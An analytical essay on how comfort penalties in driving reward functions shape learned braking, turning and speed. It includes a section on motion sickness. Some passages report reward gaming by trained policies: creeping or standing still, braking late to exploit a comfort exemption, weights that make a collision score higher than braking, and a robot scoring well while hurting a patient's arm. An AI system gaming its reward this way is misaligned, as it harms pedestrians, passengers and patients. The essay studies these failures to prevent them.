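The comparisons below are derived from the formulas and show which drive scores higher under each one. A trained policy may drive differently. Unless stated otherwise, the comparisons multiply each penalty by the time step's length before summing and assume that braking starts and ends instantly.

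The absolute-value penalty is 1 × 14 = 14 for the gentle stop and 7 × 2 = 14 for the hard one. The two are equal because acceleration multiplied by time is change in speed, so every stop from 14 m/s that involves only braking has a penalty of 14. A trip that begins and ends at rest, with one cruise at 14 m/s in between, has a total penalty of 28. With a cruise at 10 m/s, the total is 20. The penalty discourages high cruising speeds and needless slowing down and speeding up, but it does not depend on how hard the car brakes.

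The same arithmetic explains why Surmann and colleagues' aggressiveness reward ends with a penalty on changes in acceleration. A policy rewarded for absolute acceleration can increase its reward by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down, and they included the penalty to prevent this switching between throttle and brake.

Squaring the acceleration breaks the tie in favour of the gentle stop, which gets a penalty of 1² × 14 = 14, against 7² × 2 = 98 for the hard one. A fixed penalty of 0.1 for every 0.1 s step with non-zero acceleration, as in LeTS-Drive, favours the hard stop instead, with a total of 2 against 14 for the gentle one. The fixed penalty favours hard braking only if the vehicle can vary how hard it brakes. If it has a single braking strength, the fixed penalty is a rescaled absolute-value penalty.

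All of these are cases of one rule. Braking from speed V at a constant deceleration b takes V/b seconds, so a penalty of b to the power p adds up to

total = V · b^(p − 1)

If the exponent p is above 1, the total penalty for a stop grows with the braking rate b, so gentle braking is penalised less. If p is 1, the total does not depend on b. If p is below 1, harder braking is penalised less, as with the square-root penalty. Its designers limit braking to 4 m/s² and divide the braking rate by this limit before taking the square root. On this term alone, braking at 1 m/s² for 14 seconds gives a penalty of 7, while braking at the full 4 m/s² for 3.5 seconds gives 3.5.

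Control engineers have other names for the three main cases. *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) distinguishes minimising the time during which any control is applied (p = 0), minimum fuel (p = 1) and minimum energy (p = 2). The first is useful when leaving the controls idle saves something, such as energy when a train coasts, but it isn't an obvious model of comfort.

*Characterization of maximum hands-off control* (Chatterjee, Nagahara and colleagues, 2016) works through a stopping problem much like the one above. An object 10 units from its target approaches at a speed of 3, can brake at no more than 1, and must be at rest on the target after 5 units of time. Minimising the time with non-zero control makes it coast for 1.83 units, brake fully for 3 and then rest. For the absolute-value penalty, the paper's numerical solution spreads the braking out. But every solution that only brakes has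 the same absolute total, 3, so this is one of many equally good answers. When a learning algorithm faces such a tie, something else determines the result, and in a driving reward that is usually time. Time favours the hard stop, which reaches the line 6 seconds sooner in the problem above.

For a stop in exactly 98 m, the lowest possible squared penalty is 12.4, slightly below the 14 for constant braking. To achieve it, the car starts braking at 1.33 m/s² and eases off steadily to zero over 21 seconds. Unless the reward also penalises time, a squared penalty therefore favours early braking and a long, slow crawl to the line. Passengers on the German test track disliked braking that began too soon.

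### What discounting does to a late stop

Discounting makes later penalties smaller, and a car that brakes late postpones the whole penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step of 0.1 s, the absolute-value penalty falls from 14 for both stops to 7.55 for the gentle stop and 6.97 for the hard one. The hard stop now has the lower penalty, even before adding any reward for the time saved. The squared penalty still favours the gentle stop, at 7.55 compared with 48.8 for the hard one.

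Even the squared penalty favours the hard stop once the discount factor drops below about 0.943 per 0.1 s step. Knox and colleagues list one driving system, CIRL, with a factor of 0.9 per 0.1 s. Its reward has no acceleration penalty, but if a designer added a squared one, the total would be 1.00 for the gentle stop and 0.08 for the hard stop. A penalty six seconds ahead would retain only 0.2% of its weight.

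The effect of the discount factor depends on the length of the time step. In Knox and colleagues' survey, researchers apply 0.99 to steps that range from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds. A penalty ten seconds ahead keeps about 5% of its weight with the shortest step and 95% with the longest. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka apply 0.99 every 0.4 seconds. With that setting, the absolute-value penalties for the two stops are again almost equal, at 11.86 and 11.80.

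Published papers often omit the discount factor or the duration of a time step. For seven of the ten rewards they examined most closely, Knox and colleagues got the discount factor at least partly by corresponding with the researchers. In one case, the first author did not know how much simulated time a step represented. A reader of that paper cannot work out whether its penalties favour early or late braking.

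### Turning: yaw rate, steering angle and lateral acceleration

A penalty on absolute yaw rate has the same weakness as one on absolute acceleration. Yaw rate multiplied by time gives the change in heading, so the penalty for a right-angle turn adds up to π/2, or 1.57, at any speed. For example, a car taking the turn on a radius of 15 m at 5 m/s turns at 0.33 rad/s for 4.7 seconds, with a lateral acceleration of 1.67 m/s². At 8 m/s it turns at 0.53 rad/s for 2.9 seconds, and the lateral acceleration rises to 4.27 m/s².

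The squared yaw-rate penalty distinguishes the two turns only weakly. It rises by 60%, from 0.52 to 0.84, while the lateral acceleration rises by 156%. A squared penalty on lateral acceleration rises from 13.1 to 53.6, because for a given bend it grows with the cube of speed. The absolute-value penalty on lateral acceleration also grows with speed here, from 7.9 to 12.6, because it equals speed times the change in heading, so the tie in the braking example is specific to longitudinal acceleration.

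Discounting slightly favours the slower turn, because that car incurs more of its penalty later. If both cars enter the bend at the same moment and the discount factor is 0.99 per 0.1 s, the absolute yaw-rate penalty is 1.26 for the slower car and 1.37 for the faster one. This gap is small compared with the difference in what the passengers feel.

A fixed limit on yaw rate is a poor stand-in for comfort because the lateral acceleration it allows rises with speed. A limit of 0.1 rad/s allows 3 m/s² at 30 m/s but only 0.5 m/s² at 5 m/s, so a limit strict enough for comfort on the motorway would make the car creep around street corners.

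An absolute yaw-rate penalty does discourage some things:

- **Weaving.** Every swing of the heading and every correction adds to the total.
- **Lane changes, especially short ones.** Moving 3.5 m sideways over 100 m of road takes roughly 0.14 radians of turning in all, and doing it over 50 m takes 0.28. At 20 m/s the shorter manoeuvre has about four times the lateral acceleration for twice the penalty.
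- **Routes with more turns.** Three right turns around a block cost 4.71, compared with 1.57 for one left turn.

If the route is fixed and the car keeps to its lane, the penalty has little influence on the driving. The policy cannot reduce the total penalty by slowing down for a bend.

Penalties on the steering angle are worse, because they can penalise the faster turn less. On a 15 m radius, a car with 2.8 m between its axles holds its front wheels at about 0.185 radians at any speed, but the faster car holds them there for less time. With Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's formula, the total penalty for the turn is 0.80 at 5 m/s and 0.50 at 8 m/s. The turning ratio in Abouelazm and colleagues' formula has the same effect if θ̇ is the yaw rate, because yaw rate divided by speed is the curvature of the path, which is the same at any speed. Their formula also has an acceleration term, which would offset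 this if it included lateral acceleration, but they do not specify the direction.

### Jerk, time steps and sensor noise

Penalties on jerk depend just as much on the exponent. If the braking force rises once and falls once, the absolute changes in acceleration add up to twice the peak deceleration. The total is 2 for the gentle stop and 14 for the hard one, whether the braking builds up instantly or over a full second. For a single stop, an absolute-value jerk penalty therefore penalises peak acceleration and does not encourage the softer onset that most designers want from it. It may still suit passengers, since ratings in the Delft simulator followed peak acceleration closely and showed no harm from jerk.

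A squared jerk penalty makes braking start more gently. Building up steadily to a deceleration b over a time τ adds a penalty of b²/τ, so reaching 1 m/s² adds 1 if it takes a second and 5 if it takes a fifth of a second. Holding that deceleration adds nothing more until the brakes are released.

The fourth root has the opposite effect. In the traffic-signal reward, a step lasts 0.04 s and the maximum jerk is 150 m/s³. Reaching 1 m/s² in a single step incurs a penalty of 0.64, while spreading the same change over 25 steps, or one second, incurs a total of 7.1. The formula therefore penalises the smooth onset eleven times as heavily as the jolt. The trained policies nevertheless had lower jerk than the human drivers in the comparison data, so other influences seem to have outweighed this pressure towards abrupt changes. One possible reason is that the formula also favours long stretches with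 no jerk, and the reward has five other terms that affect braking.

The time step also affects the calculated jerk. If the acceleration jumps by 1 m/s² between two steps, the calculated jerk is 1 m/s³ with steps of 1 s, 10 m/s³ with steps of 0.1 s and 25 m/s³ with steps of 0.04 s. Squaring the jerk magnifies the difference. Braoui and colleagues report a low average jerk of 0.205 m/s³ for their comfort policy, but they calculate jerk over steps of 1 s, so a tap on the brakes that begins and ends within the same second would barely affect the figure.

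Changing the simulator's time step changes the trade-off between acceleration and jerk even if the weights stay the same and jerk is divided by a maximum that depends on the step. In Abouelazm and colleagues' formula, the maximum jerk is the maximum acceleration divided by the time step, so the time step cancels and the jerk ratio becomes the change in acceleration divided by 8 m/s². But the reward counts the acceleration ratio at every step, so its sum still depends on the number of steps. The total penalty for the hard stop is 8% higher than for the gentle one with steps of 0.1 s and 32% higher with steps of 0.4 s.

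A fixed penalty per time step has a simpler version of this fault. Halving the time step doubles the number of these penalties, while one-off rewards and penalties, such as those for arriving or colliding, stay the same.

On a real vehicle, a shorter time step also magnifies the effect of sensor noise on jerk. If the accelerometer's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², the errors in jerk have a standard deviation of 0.7 m/s³ at ten readings a second and 1.8 m/s³ at twenty-five. Even for a car in steady motion, a squared-jerk penalty would grow by 0.5 every second at the lower rate and by 3.1 at the higher. Because this growth depends on how long the drive lasts and not on how comfortable it is, it would favour drives that end sooner.

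### Thresholds, peaks and multipliers

Many designers want to penalise only harsh motion. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) penalises jerk only from 2 m/s³ and front-wheel angle only from 0.30 radians. Driving more gently below a threshold does not reduce the penalty, and the full penalty applies just above it.

With the noise described above, a perfectly steady car would appear to cross the 2 m/s³ threshold on about 0.5% of steps at ten readings a second and about a quarter of steps at twenty-five. Hu and colleagues trained in simulation, so this would matter only if someone applied their formula to recorded drives.

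A more basic flaw is that the steering threshold is far too high for motorway speeds. Hu and colleagues tested their policy partly on a motorway where vehicles aimed for 90 to 120 km/h. At 90 km/h, a wheel angle of 0.30 radians would mean a lateral acceleration of about 69 m/s², or 7 g, and the tyres would lose their grip long before that. An uncomfortable swerve at that speed needs an angle of only around 0.01 radians, which is too small to be penalised. The printed formula also keeps the signs of jerk and steering angle. Taken literally, it would reward a sudden increase in braking, which is negative jerk, but the researchers presumably meant the absolute values.

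*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) applies a fixed penalty to each step in which longitudinal acceleration exceeds 3 m/s², another if lateral acceleration does, and a third if jerk in either direction exceeds 5 m/s³. The 3 m/s² limit is above the level that the Delft participants called terrible.

Fixed penalties also encourage a policy that can't stay within the acceleration limit to brake as hard as possible. Leaving jerk aside, a stop from 14 m/s at exactly 3 m/s² incurs no penalty. At 3.1 m/s² the stop lasts 4.5 seconds and incurs 45 penalties, while at 7 m/s² it lasts 2 seconds and incurs only 20. Penalising the excess over 3 m/s² removes this incentive, because the totals become 0.45 for the gentler stop and 8 for the harder one.

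A hard limit goes further than a threshold by making violations impossible. Rothenhäusler and colleagues observe that penalties make violations rarer but never rule them out, because comfort competes with progress. Their system therefore enforces a permitted range of steering, which shrinks with the square of speed. At high speed, most of a fixed set of steering commands would fall outside this range, and cutting them back to the limit would leave the policy with few options besides the extremes. The system instead recalculates the whole set at every step. Within the limits, motion is as free as it is below a threshold.

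A penalty on the peak acceleration of the whole drive would be 1 for the gentle stop and 7 for the hard one. None of the rewards described here uses it, perhaps because a peak is awkward to express as a sum of step rewards. The designer can penalise each new peak by the amount it exceeds the previous one, but must let the policy observe the peak so far. After one emergency stop at 7 m/s², later stops up to that level add no penalty. Resetting the peak for each manoeuvre would avoid this, but the designer would have to define where a manoeuvre ends. Raising acceleration to a high power is a simpler approximation, and the shock method in ISO 2631 uses the sixth power for the same purpose.

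*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by several factors instead of subtracting a comfort penalty, and the comfort factor never falls below 0.5. Discomfort can therefore halve the reward for moving forward but cannot make it negative, so the car gains nothing by standing still to avoid discomfort. The reward lost to a jolt depends on the distance covered while it lasts. In the hard stop, the car brakes over only the last 14 m of the 98. If the comfort factor stayed at its minimum throughout the braking, the car would lose half the progress reward for those 14 m, or about 7% of the total for the approach. It would lose almost no reward for braking harshly at low speed, because it covers very little ground.

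### The forms compared

The braking figures are for the stop from 14 m/s, and the turning figures are for the right-angle turn at 5 and 8 m/s. All are derived from the formulas without discounting, except where the table gives a discount factor.

| Penalty | Gentle stop or slow turn | Hard stop or fast turn | Driving it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking: 0.1 per 0.1 s step with any acceleration | 14 | 2 | Long cruising, then the hardest possible braking |
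| Braking: square root of acceleration | 14 | 5.3 | Short, hard braking |
| Braking: absolute acceleration | 14 | 14 | Lower cruising speeds and fewer changes of speed, with no preference on harshness |
| Braking: absolute acceleration, discounted at 0.99 per 0.1 s | 7.55 | 6.97 | Late, hard braking |
| Braking: squared acceleration | 14 | 98 | Early, gentle braking |
| Braking: absolute change in acceleration | 2 | 14 | Low peaks, however abruptly they begin |
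| Braking: one charge per 0.1 s step above 3 m/s² | 0 | 20 | Braking just below the limit, or far above it |
| Braking: peak acceleration | 1 | 7 | Low peaks until the first hard stop, then anything up to that level |
| Turning: absolute yaw rate | 1.57 | 1.57 | Straighter routes and less weaving, at any speed in the bend |
| Turning: squared yaw rate | 0.52 | 0.84 | Somewhat slower turns |
| Turning: half the squared steering angle per 0.1 s step | 0.80 | 0.50 | Faster turns |
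| Turning: absolute lateral acceleration | 7.9 | 12.6 | Slower turns |
| Turning: squared lateral acceleration | 13.1 | 53.6 | Much slower turns |

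## Setting the weight of comfort against time and safety

A parked car has no acceleration, jerk or yaw rate, so it gets the best possible score under every formula in the table above. A policy trained on a comfort penalty alone would learn not to move. The other reward terms make it drive, and the weight of comfort relative to progress and time determines how briskly.

### Standing still and creeping

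If the reward includes a bonus for arriving and a penalty on acceleration, but no penalty on time, the best policy is to drive very slowly. Suppose the penalty is w_a times the squared acceleration, summed over time, and the car accelerates at rate b, cruises at speed v, then brakes at rate b. The total penalty is 2·w_a·v·b, which is 28w_a at 14 m/s and 1 m/s², but only 0.2w_a at 1 m/s and 0.1 m/s².

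Training can also get stuck before the policy has learned to drive. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *CaRL* when they combined four reward terms in the ratio used by nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. The weights are 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision (how soon the car would hit something at its present course and speed), 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A stationary car gets full marks on the last three, which make up 11 of the 16 points. When an untrained policy first tries to move, it risks losing those points and makes little progress, so training tends to push it back to standing still.

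For that reason, this reward made the driving worse in preliminary experiments in the CARLA simulator. It worked well in nuPlan, where each car starts at the recorded human driver's speed and so cannot avoid driving. The overall score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 and its comfort component from 89.1 to 97.1, although the policy also trained on twice as much data.

The usual remedy is to penalise elapsed time. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, subtracts a constant at every step to keep the vehicle from standing idle or spinning on the spot, and sets the constant by automated search. The constant has to outweigh another term in the reward, which penalises every change between forward, reverse and standstill, including setting off.

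### What a weight implies

Let each second cost w_T, and consider a car that must stop from speed V. Braking at a constant rate b takes V/b seconds. Cruising over the same stretch would have taken half as long, so the stop loses V/(2b) seconds. The squared penalty adds w_a·V·b:

cost = w_T · V/(2b) + w_a · V · b

Harder braking shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the cheapest rate:

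b = √( w_T / (2w_a) )

The speed V cancels out, so the cheapest rate is the same from 30 km/h as from 100 km/h.

In a bend of radius R, a car at speed v has a lateral acceleration a = v²/R and takes a time proportional to R/v. If lateral acceleration carries the same weight w_a, the cost of the bend is proportional to (w_T + w_a·a²)/√a, which is smallest at

a = √( w_T / (3w_a) )

The weight also affects cruising speed. Between two stops a distance D apart, the optimal speed under the reward is √(D·b/2), where b is the optimal braking rate and the car also accelerates at b.

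| | w_T = 2w_a | w_T = 8w_a |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest constant braking | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Cheapest steady cornering | 0.82 m/s² | 1.63 m/s² |
| Speed in a long bend of 150 m radius | 11.1 m/s | 15.7 m/s |
| Cruising speed between stops 200 m apart | 10.0 m/s | 14.1 m/s |

On the scale from the Delft simulator, the accelerations in the first column rate as "so-so" for both braking and cornering, and those in the second rate as "very bad" for braking and "bad" for cornering. Because acceleration grows with the square root of the weight on time, quadrupling that weight only doubles the accelerations.

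These formulas assume constant braking, which does not quite minimise the total penalty. If the car can start braking early enough, the optimal stop increases deceleration steadily from zero to √(w_T/w_a), reaching that peak just as the car comes to rest. For w_T = 2w_a, the peak is 1.41 m/s² rather than 1.0, and the total penalty is 6% lower than with constant braking. A policy that found this solution would end every stop with a jolt unless the reward also penalised jerk.

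The cornering formula holds only for long bends, because it ignores the braking beforehand and the speeding up afterwards. For example, a car that otherwise travels at 14 m/s may have to make a right-angle turn with a radius of 15 m. With w_T = 2w_a, the total penalty is lowest when the car takes the turn at about 4.7 m/s, which means a lateral acceleration of 1.5 m/s². This is nearly twice the value in the table, because slowing down further would add more penalty for braking than it removed in the turn.

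With an absolute-value penalty, the cost of a stop is

cost = w_T · V/(2b) + w_a · V

The second term no longer contains b, so harder braking always increases the reward, up to the vehicle's limit. A larger w_a doesn't make the braking gentler. It only makes the car cruise more slowly or, if w_a is large enough, not set off. In steady bends, however, the absolute-value penalty does have an optimum, at a = w_T/w_a.

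### From accepted accelerations to a weight

A designer can run the calculation backwards, starting from the accelerations that passengers accept and solving for the weights:

- for braking, w_a = w_T / (2b²)
- for long bends, w_a = w_T / (3a²)

The Delft limits for "so-so" are 1.13 m/s² for braking and 0.98 m/s² sideways. With a time penalty of 1 per second, these give weights of 0.39 and 0.35. The sideways weight is slightly smaller, even though people tolerate sideways motion less, because equal weights already produce gentler cornering than braking. But for the street corner above, the sideways weight has to be about 0.84 to hold the car to 0.98 m/s². No single weight gives the same lateral acceleration in both bends, so a designer has to decide which bend matters more or add a limit.

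The procedure needs a value for w_T, and many rewards do not contain one. A reward per metre, for example, adds up to the same total however long the route takes. Jaeger and colleagues include no time penalty and rely on discounting to create urgency. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s, delaying everything by one second loses about 10% of the discounted reward still ahead, so w_T is roughly a tenth of that reward and changes during the drive. Where four times as much reward lies ahead, the optimal braking is twice as hard, even with the same comfort weight.

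### When a crash scores higher than braking

A weight that suits ordinary driving can fail badly in an emergency. Suppose w_a is 0.2 and w_T is 0.4, which gives comfortable braking at 1.0 m/s². A pedestrian steps out 14 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s. The car can stop in time only by braking at 7 m/s² for two seconds, which incurs a comfort penalty of 0.2 × 7² × 2 = 19.6. If the penalty for a collision is 10, hitting the pedestrian scores higher than stopping.

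Stopping for a more distant hazard incurs a smaller penalty. For a stop from 14 m/s, the penalty is 2.8 times the braking rate, so it exceeds 10 only if the car must brake harder than about 3.6 m/s², which happens when the hazard appears less than 27 m ahead. The policy would stop properly at every red light and visible queue, and the fault would show only in rare, sudden cases.

The collision penalty has to be well above 19.6, because a collision is seldom certain. With a penalty of 100, emergency braking gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of a crash is above about 20%. For a policy to brake hard at a 1% risk, the penalty has to be at least 1,960.

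A time penalty creates a similar conflict. If an obstacle blocks the road and each second of waiting behind it incurs a penalty of 0.4, the total exceeds a collision penalty of 10 after 25 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues open their 2025 paper with this case, which they take from Knox and colleagues. In their own reward design, an over-long wait ends without a penalty, so that the policy is not discouraged from letting other vehicles pass.

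The same test can be applied to published weights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) randomly draws two weights for each simulated car: a comfort penalty between 0 and 0.01 for every step above 3 m/s², and a collision factor C between 0 and 1. The penalty for a collision at speed v is C(1 + 0.1v). At ten steps a second, the emergency stop incurs a penalty of up to 0.2, and a collision at 14 m/s incurs 2.4C. If the draws are independent, about 4% of cars receive a smaller penalty for crashing than for stopping. A collision does not end the drive for those cars, because that happens only when C is at least 0.5. Some recklessness may be welcome in simulated traffic, but a designer should not use such a combination of weights for a car with passengers.

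*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also draws its weights at random, with a comfort penalty of up to 0.0333 for each limit exceeded and a collision penalty between 0 and 3. It then adds 0.1v to the collision penalty, where v is the speed in m/s. At 14 m/s the collision penalty is therefore at least 1.4, while the penalty for the emergency stop is at most about 0.73 at ten steps a second, so braking scores higher whichever weights are drawn.

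### Remedies and the faults they introduce

The simplest remedy is a much larger collision penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which helps estimate how large it should be. If passengers value an hour at $20, a second costs $0.0056, and comfortable braking at 1 m/s² corresponds to a w_a of $0.0028. The emergency stop then costs about 27 cents. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. At that price, the stop is worthwhile if it removes a one-in-43-million chance of killing someone. The conflict between comfort and emergency braking thus comes mostly from collision penalties that are far too low.

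One reason to keep collision penalties low is that the policy crashes often early in training. With a realistic penalty, it would correctly learn not to drive. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well.

Another approach treats safety as a constraint, so training maximises progress and comfort among policies whose collision rate stays below a cap. The designer has to choose the cap instead of a collision penalty. A policy just under the cap has no incentive to avoid its remaining collisions, and a car that never moves may stay under it. Jaeger and colleagues instead end the drive at any collision, which forfeits the reward for all the progress still to come. Discomfort reduces the progress reward only while it lasts, so a hard stop loses just a few metres'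 worth. Crashes are deterred less near the destination, where the car has little reward left to lose beyond a deduction of one point out of a hundred.

Lexicographic ordering compares actions on the most important objective first and uses the next only to break ties. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system with four ranked goals: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. Comfort can then never override safety. But exact ties are rare, and if one action is even slightly safer, comfort doesn't affect the choice. The system therefore gives each goal a threshold beyond which differences stop counting, which someone has to tune by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues also object that a strict order cannot represent two equally important goals. They recommend Rulebooks, which rank rules without thresholds and allow some to share a rank.

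A designer can also switch the comfort penalty off in emergencies, but the policy may then learn to create them. Suppose the penalty lapses whenever the time to collision falls below two seconds, and a stationary queue is visible 98 m ahead. With the weights above, braking at once at 1 m/s² incurs a comfort penalty of 2.0 before the exemption begins and loses seven seconds. Driving on until the queue is 28 m away and then braking at 3.5 m/s² incurs no comfort penalty and loses only two seconds. The policy would therefore learn to brake late and hard in everyday traffic. A safer rule would waive the penalty only if the hazard appeared too late for a comfortable stop. A simulator can work this out because it controls when hazards appear.

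Some designs penalise braking less than speeding up. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* does so by scaling acceleration to a maximum of 2 m/s² and braking to a maximum of 4 m/s². This eases the conflict, although the Delft participants minded braking slightly more than acceleration. Penalties specifically on braking worsen the conflict, and they are common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a brake cost or reward as a comfort term in five papers, compared with four for jerk.

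No choice of weights helps if the policy cannot brake hard. A car travelling at 14 m/s stops in 14 m when braking at 7 m/s², but needs 24.5 m if braking is limited to 4 m/s². In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues limit braking to 3.2 m/s², a figure they derived from recorded human driving, which increases the distance to 31 m. Ordinary driving contains few emergencies, so limits derived from it tend to exclude the braking that an emergency requires.

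### How designers choose weights in practice

Few designers derive their weights. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they chose their rewards, and all eight that answered described trial and error. The teams wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until the driving looked satisfactory.

Knox and colleagues warn that weights tuned by trial and error can overfit to the learning algorithm, traffic and length of training used during tuning. Designers will probably train the final policy for longer than the trial versions. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, and when the designer's idea of good driving changes after watching the policy.

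With w_T at 0.4, raising the comfort weight w_a from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the braking rate with the lowest total penalty from 1.4 to 1.0 m/s². In ordinary drives, a designer would see this as a modest and welcome improvement. But the change also raises the penalty for the emergency stop from 9.8 to 19.6, which is more than a collision penalty of 10. Test drives won't reveal this problem unless they include sudden hazards.

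*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem that a reward is reliable evidence of what its designers want only in the training situations they had in mind. Scenes that look easy can also expose a fault. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a driving reward led to a crash on a fairly empty road with only two other vehicles.

Language models can now tune the weights, but this weakness remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy with it and revises it after seeing the results. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, with diminishing returns. The tests used robots rather than cars, but one result is relevant to comfort. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's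 main reward even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

In their 2025 paper, Abouelazm and colleagues set most of their weights by giving each priority level a quarter of the weight of the one above, so progress gets 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. They put progress near the top because too little weight on it could produce a policy that never moves. They tuned the weight for collisions and arrivals to 50 by experiment, which makes the penalty for a collision between 25 and 50. The comfort term therefore doesn't discourage emergency braking, since it would subtract less than 1 from the reward.

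The comfort penalty may have become too small. The penalty for one step of steady braking at 1 m/s² is 0.0026, compared with a progress reward of 1 for a step at full speed. The evaluation covers collisions, progress and speed but not acceleration or jerk, so it does not show whether the comfort term changed the driving.

### What happened when the comfort weight varied

Surmann and colleagues could make a rare measurement of the comfort weight's effect because their policy can change its driving style without retraining. They varied the weights of comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness one at a time, in six steps from 0 to 1. At each step they ran 20 simulated drives, 480 in all, and drew the other three weights at random so that all four added up to 1.

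Raising the comfort weight from 0 to 1 significantly reduced both average jerk and average speed (p < 0.001 for both). In the turn at the T-junction, the speed setting peaked at 4.1 m/s, about twice the average speed of the comfort setting.

The experiment cannot separate smoothness from slowness. A slower car usually has less jerk, and because the weights add up to 1, full weight on comfort leaves none for speed. The constant bonus in the comfort reward also adds 12 points for every extra second on the road, compared with 20 for reaching the destination. The car loses points by standing still, because the penalty for needless idling is 3.5 per step and the bonus is only 1.2, but it can avoid that penalty by driving slowly. Braoui and colleagues deliberately slow the car in their comfort mode by giving speed less weight.

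No passengers rated these drives, so we don't know whether people would have found the slower setting more comfortable or just tedious. The driving was also still weak. Averaged over all settings, the policy covered only 57% of the route before the drive ended.

The efficiency setting did better on one point, as raising its weight significantly lowered average acceleration without a significant change in speed. This is probably because its formula multiplies speed by terms that shrink as throttle and acceleration grow. A car that moves very slowly therefore gets almost no efficiency reward, however smooth its ride, whereas the comfort formula gives it nearly the full bonus.

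## Slow swaying and motion sickness

A car can stay within comfortable acceleration limits and still make its passengers ill. Motion sickness depends on how slowly the motion swings back and forth and how long it lasts, as well as how strong it is. *Comfort-Oriented Motion Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft (Rajesh, 2022), cites an international survey in which 46% of respondents had been carsick to some degree in the previous five years.

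The leading explanation for motion sickness is sensory conflict. The brain predicts what the eyes, the inner ear and the rest of the body should sense, and people become ill when the signals keep differing from that prediction. A passenger reading as the car rounds a bend sees a still page while the inner ear senses sideways acceleration. Drivers seldom get sick, because they know when the car will brake or turn. The inner ear cannot sense constant velocity, so travelling at a steady speed on a straight road does not cause sickness, however fast the car is going.

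Slow swaying causes the most motion sickness, which *Optimal speed profile on a given road for motion sickness reduction* (Certosini, Capitani and Annicchiarico, 2020) attributes to how people sense their own motion. People rely mainly on sight when the motion oscillates below about 0.1 Hz (one swing every ten seconds) and mainly on the inner ear at higher frequencies. Motion is most sickening at frequencies where neither sense clearly dominates.

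### Frequency and direction

Sickness comes mostly from oscillations below about 0.5 Hz. Rajesh summarises older experiments that found somewhat different patterns in each direction:

- **Vertical:** sickness peaks at about 0.16 Hz, a rhythm familiar from ships.
- **Longitudinal:** it peaks at about 0.2 Hz.
- **Lateral:** it stays roughly level from 0.03 to 0.25 Hz and declines above that.

In *Advancing ISO 2631-1 by considering pre-emesis symptoms in carsickness*, Bos, Souman and colleagues (2024) tested all three directions at the same peak acceleration, 2 m/s². Their 96 participants, all with some history of motion sickness, sat through trials of up to 20 minutes at frequencies between 0.06 and 3.2 Hz. Every two minutes they rated their symptoms on the MISC scale, which runs from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting). The slowest oscillation carries a person 28 m from end to end, so the horizontal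 trials used a 45 m sled.

Sickness peaked at about 0.23 Hz, and the three directions differed little enough that one curve could be used for all of them. The ISO 2631 curve, which is based only on vomiting caused by vertical motion, peaks at 0.17 Hz and falls off too early at higher frequencies. Bos and colleagues conclude that it grossly underestimates carsickness. They also explain that the older lateral experiment found so much sickness at very low frequencies because it kept peak speed constant, so its slowest oscillation reached only 0.2 m/s², compared with 1.3 m/s² at 0.2 Hz. Their own experiment kept acceleration constant, which is closer to how a car moves.

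The direction of motion still matters on the road, because cars produce far more slow motion horizontally than vertically. Rajesh cites a study of bus passengers in which slow lateral acceleration had the strongest correlation with nausea, followed by longitudinal acceleration. Vertical acceleration, roll, pitch and yaw had no significant correlation with nausea. These results are another reason to penalise lateral acceleration in bends rather than yaw rate.

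### The motion sickness dose value

The usual score for a whole ride is the motion sickness dose value (MSDV), which ISO 2631 also defines. It filters the acceleration by how sickening each frequency is, adds up the square of the result, a_w, over the ride and takes the square root:

MSDV = √( ∫ a_w(t)² dt )

The motion sickness dose is measured in m/s^1.5. It grows with the length of the ride, whereas the RMS score for vibration comfort is an average. If the same motion lasts four times as long, the dose doubles.

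Bos and colleagues combine the three directions as follows, where c_x and c_y state how sickening longitudinal and lateral motion are compared with vertical motion:

MSDV_3D = √( c_x · MSDV_x² + c_y · MSDV_y² + MSDV_z² )

They had not yet published values for the two coefficients. Asua and colleagues point out that the standard explains how to interpret only the vertical dose. Researchers therefore choose their own filters and ways of combining directions, so doses from different studies are seldom comparable.

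The dose also cannot fall, although people recover. In road tests for *SimPath* (2025), a system that adapts in-car screens to driving conditions, passengers' sickness rose mostly on bends and subsided on long, straight roads. If a passenger feels sick on a mountain pass and then recovers on a motorway, the dose still includes everything accumulated on the pass.

The square of the dose is easier to use in a reward than the dose itself, because it is a sum over time steps. It is the same as the squared acceleration penalty, except that the acceleration is filtered first.

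### Two oscillations with the same acceleration

Suppose a car sways sideways for one minute with a peak acceleration of 1 m/s², at either 0.2 Hz or 2 Hz. The last row of the table uses the lateral filter from Rajesh's thesis, scaled to leave the most sickening frequencies almost unchanged.

| | 0.2 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one full swing | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Movement to either side | 63 cm | 6 mm |
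| Absolute acceleration, total | 38 | 38 |
| Squared acceleration, total | 30 | 30 |
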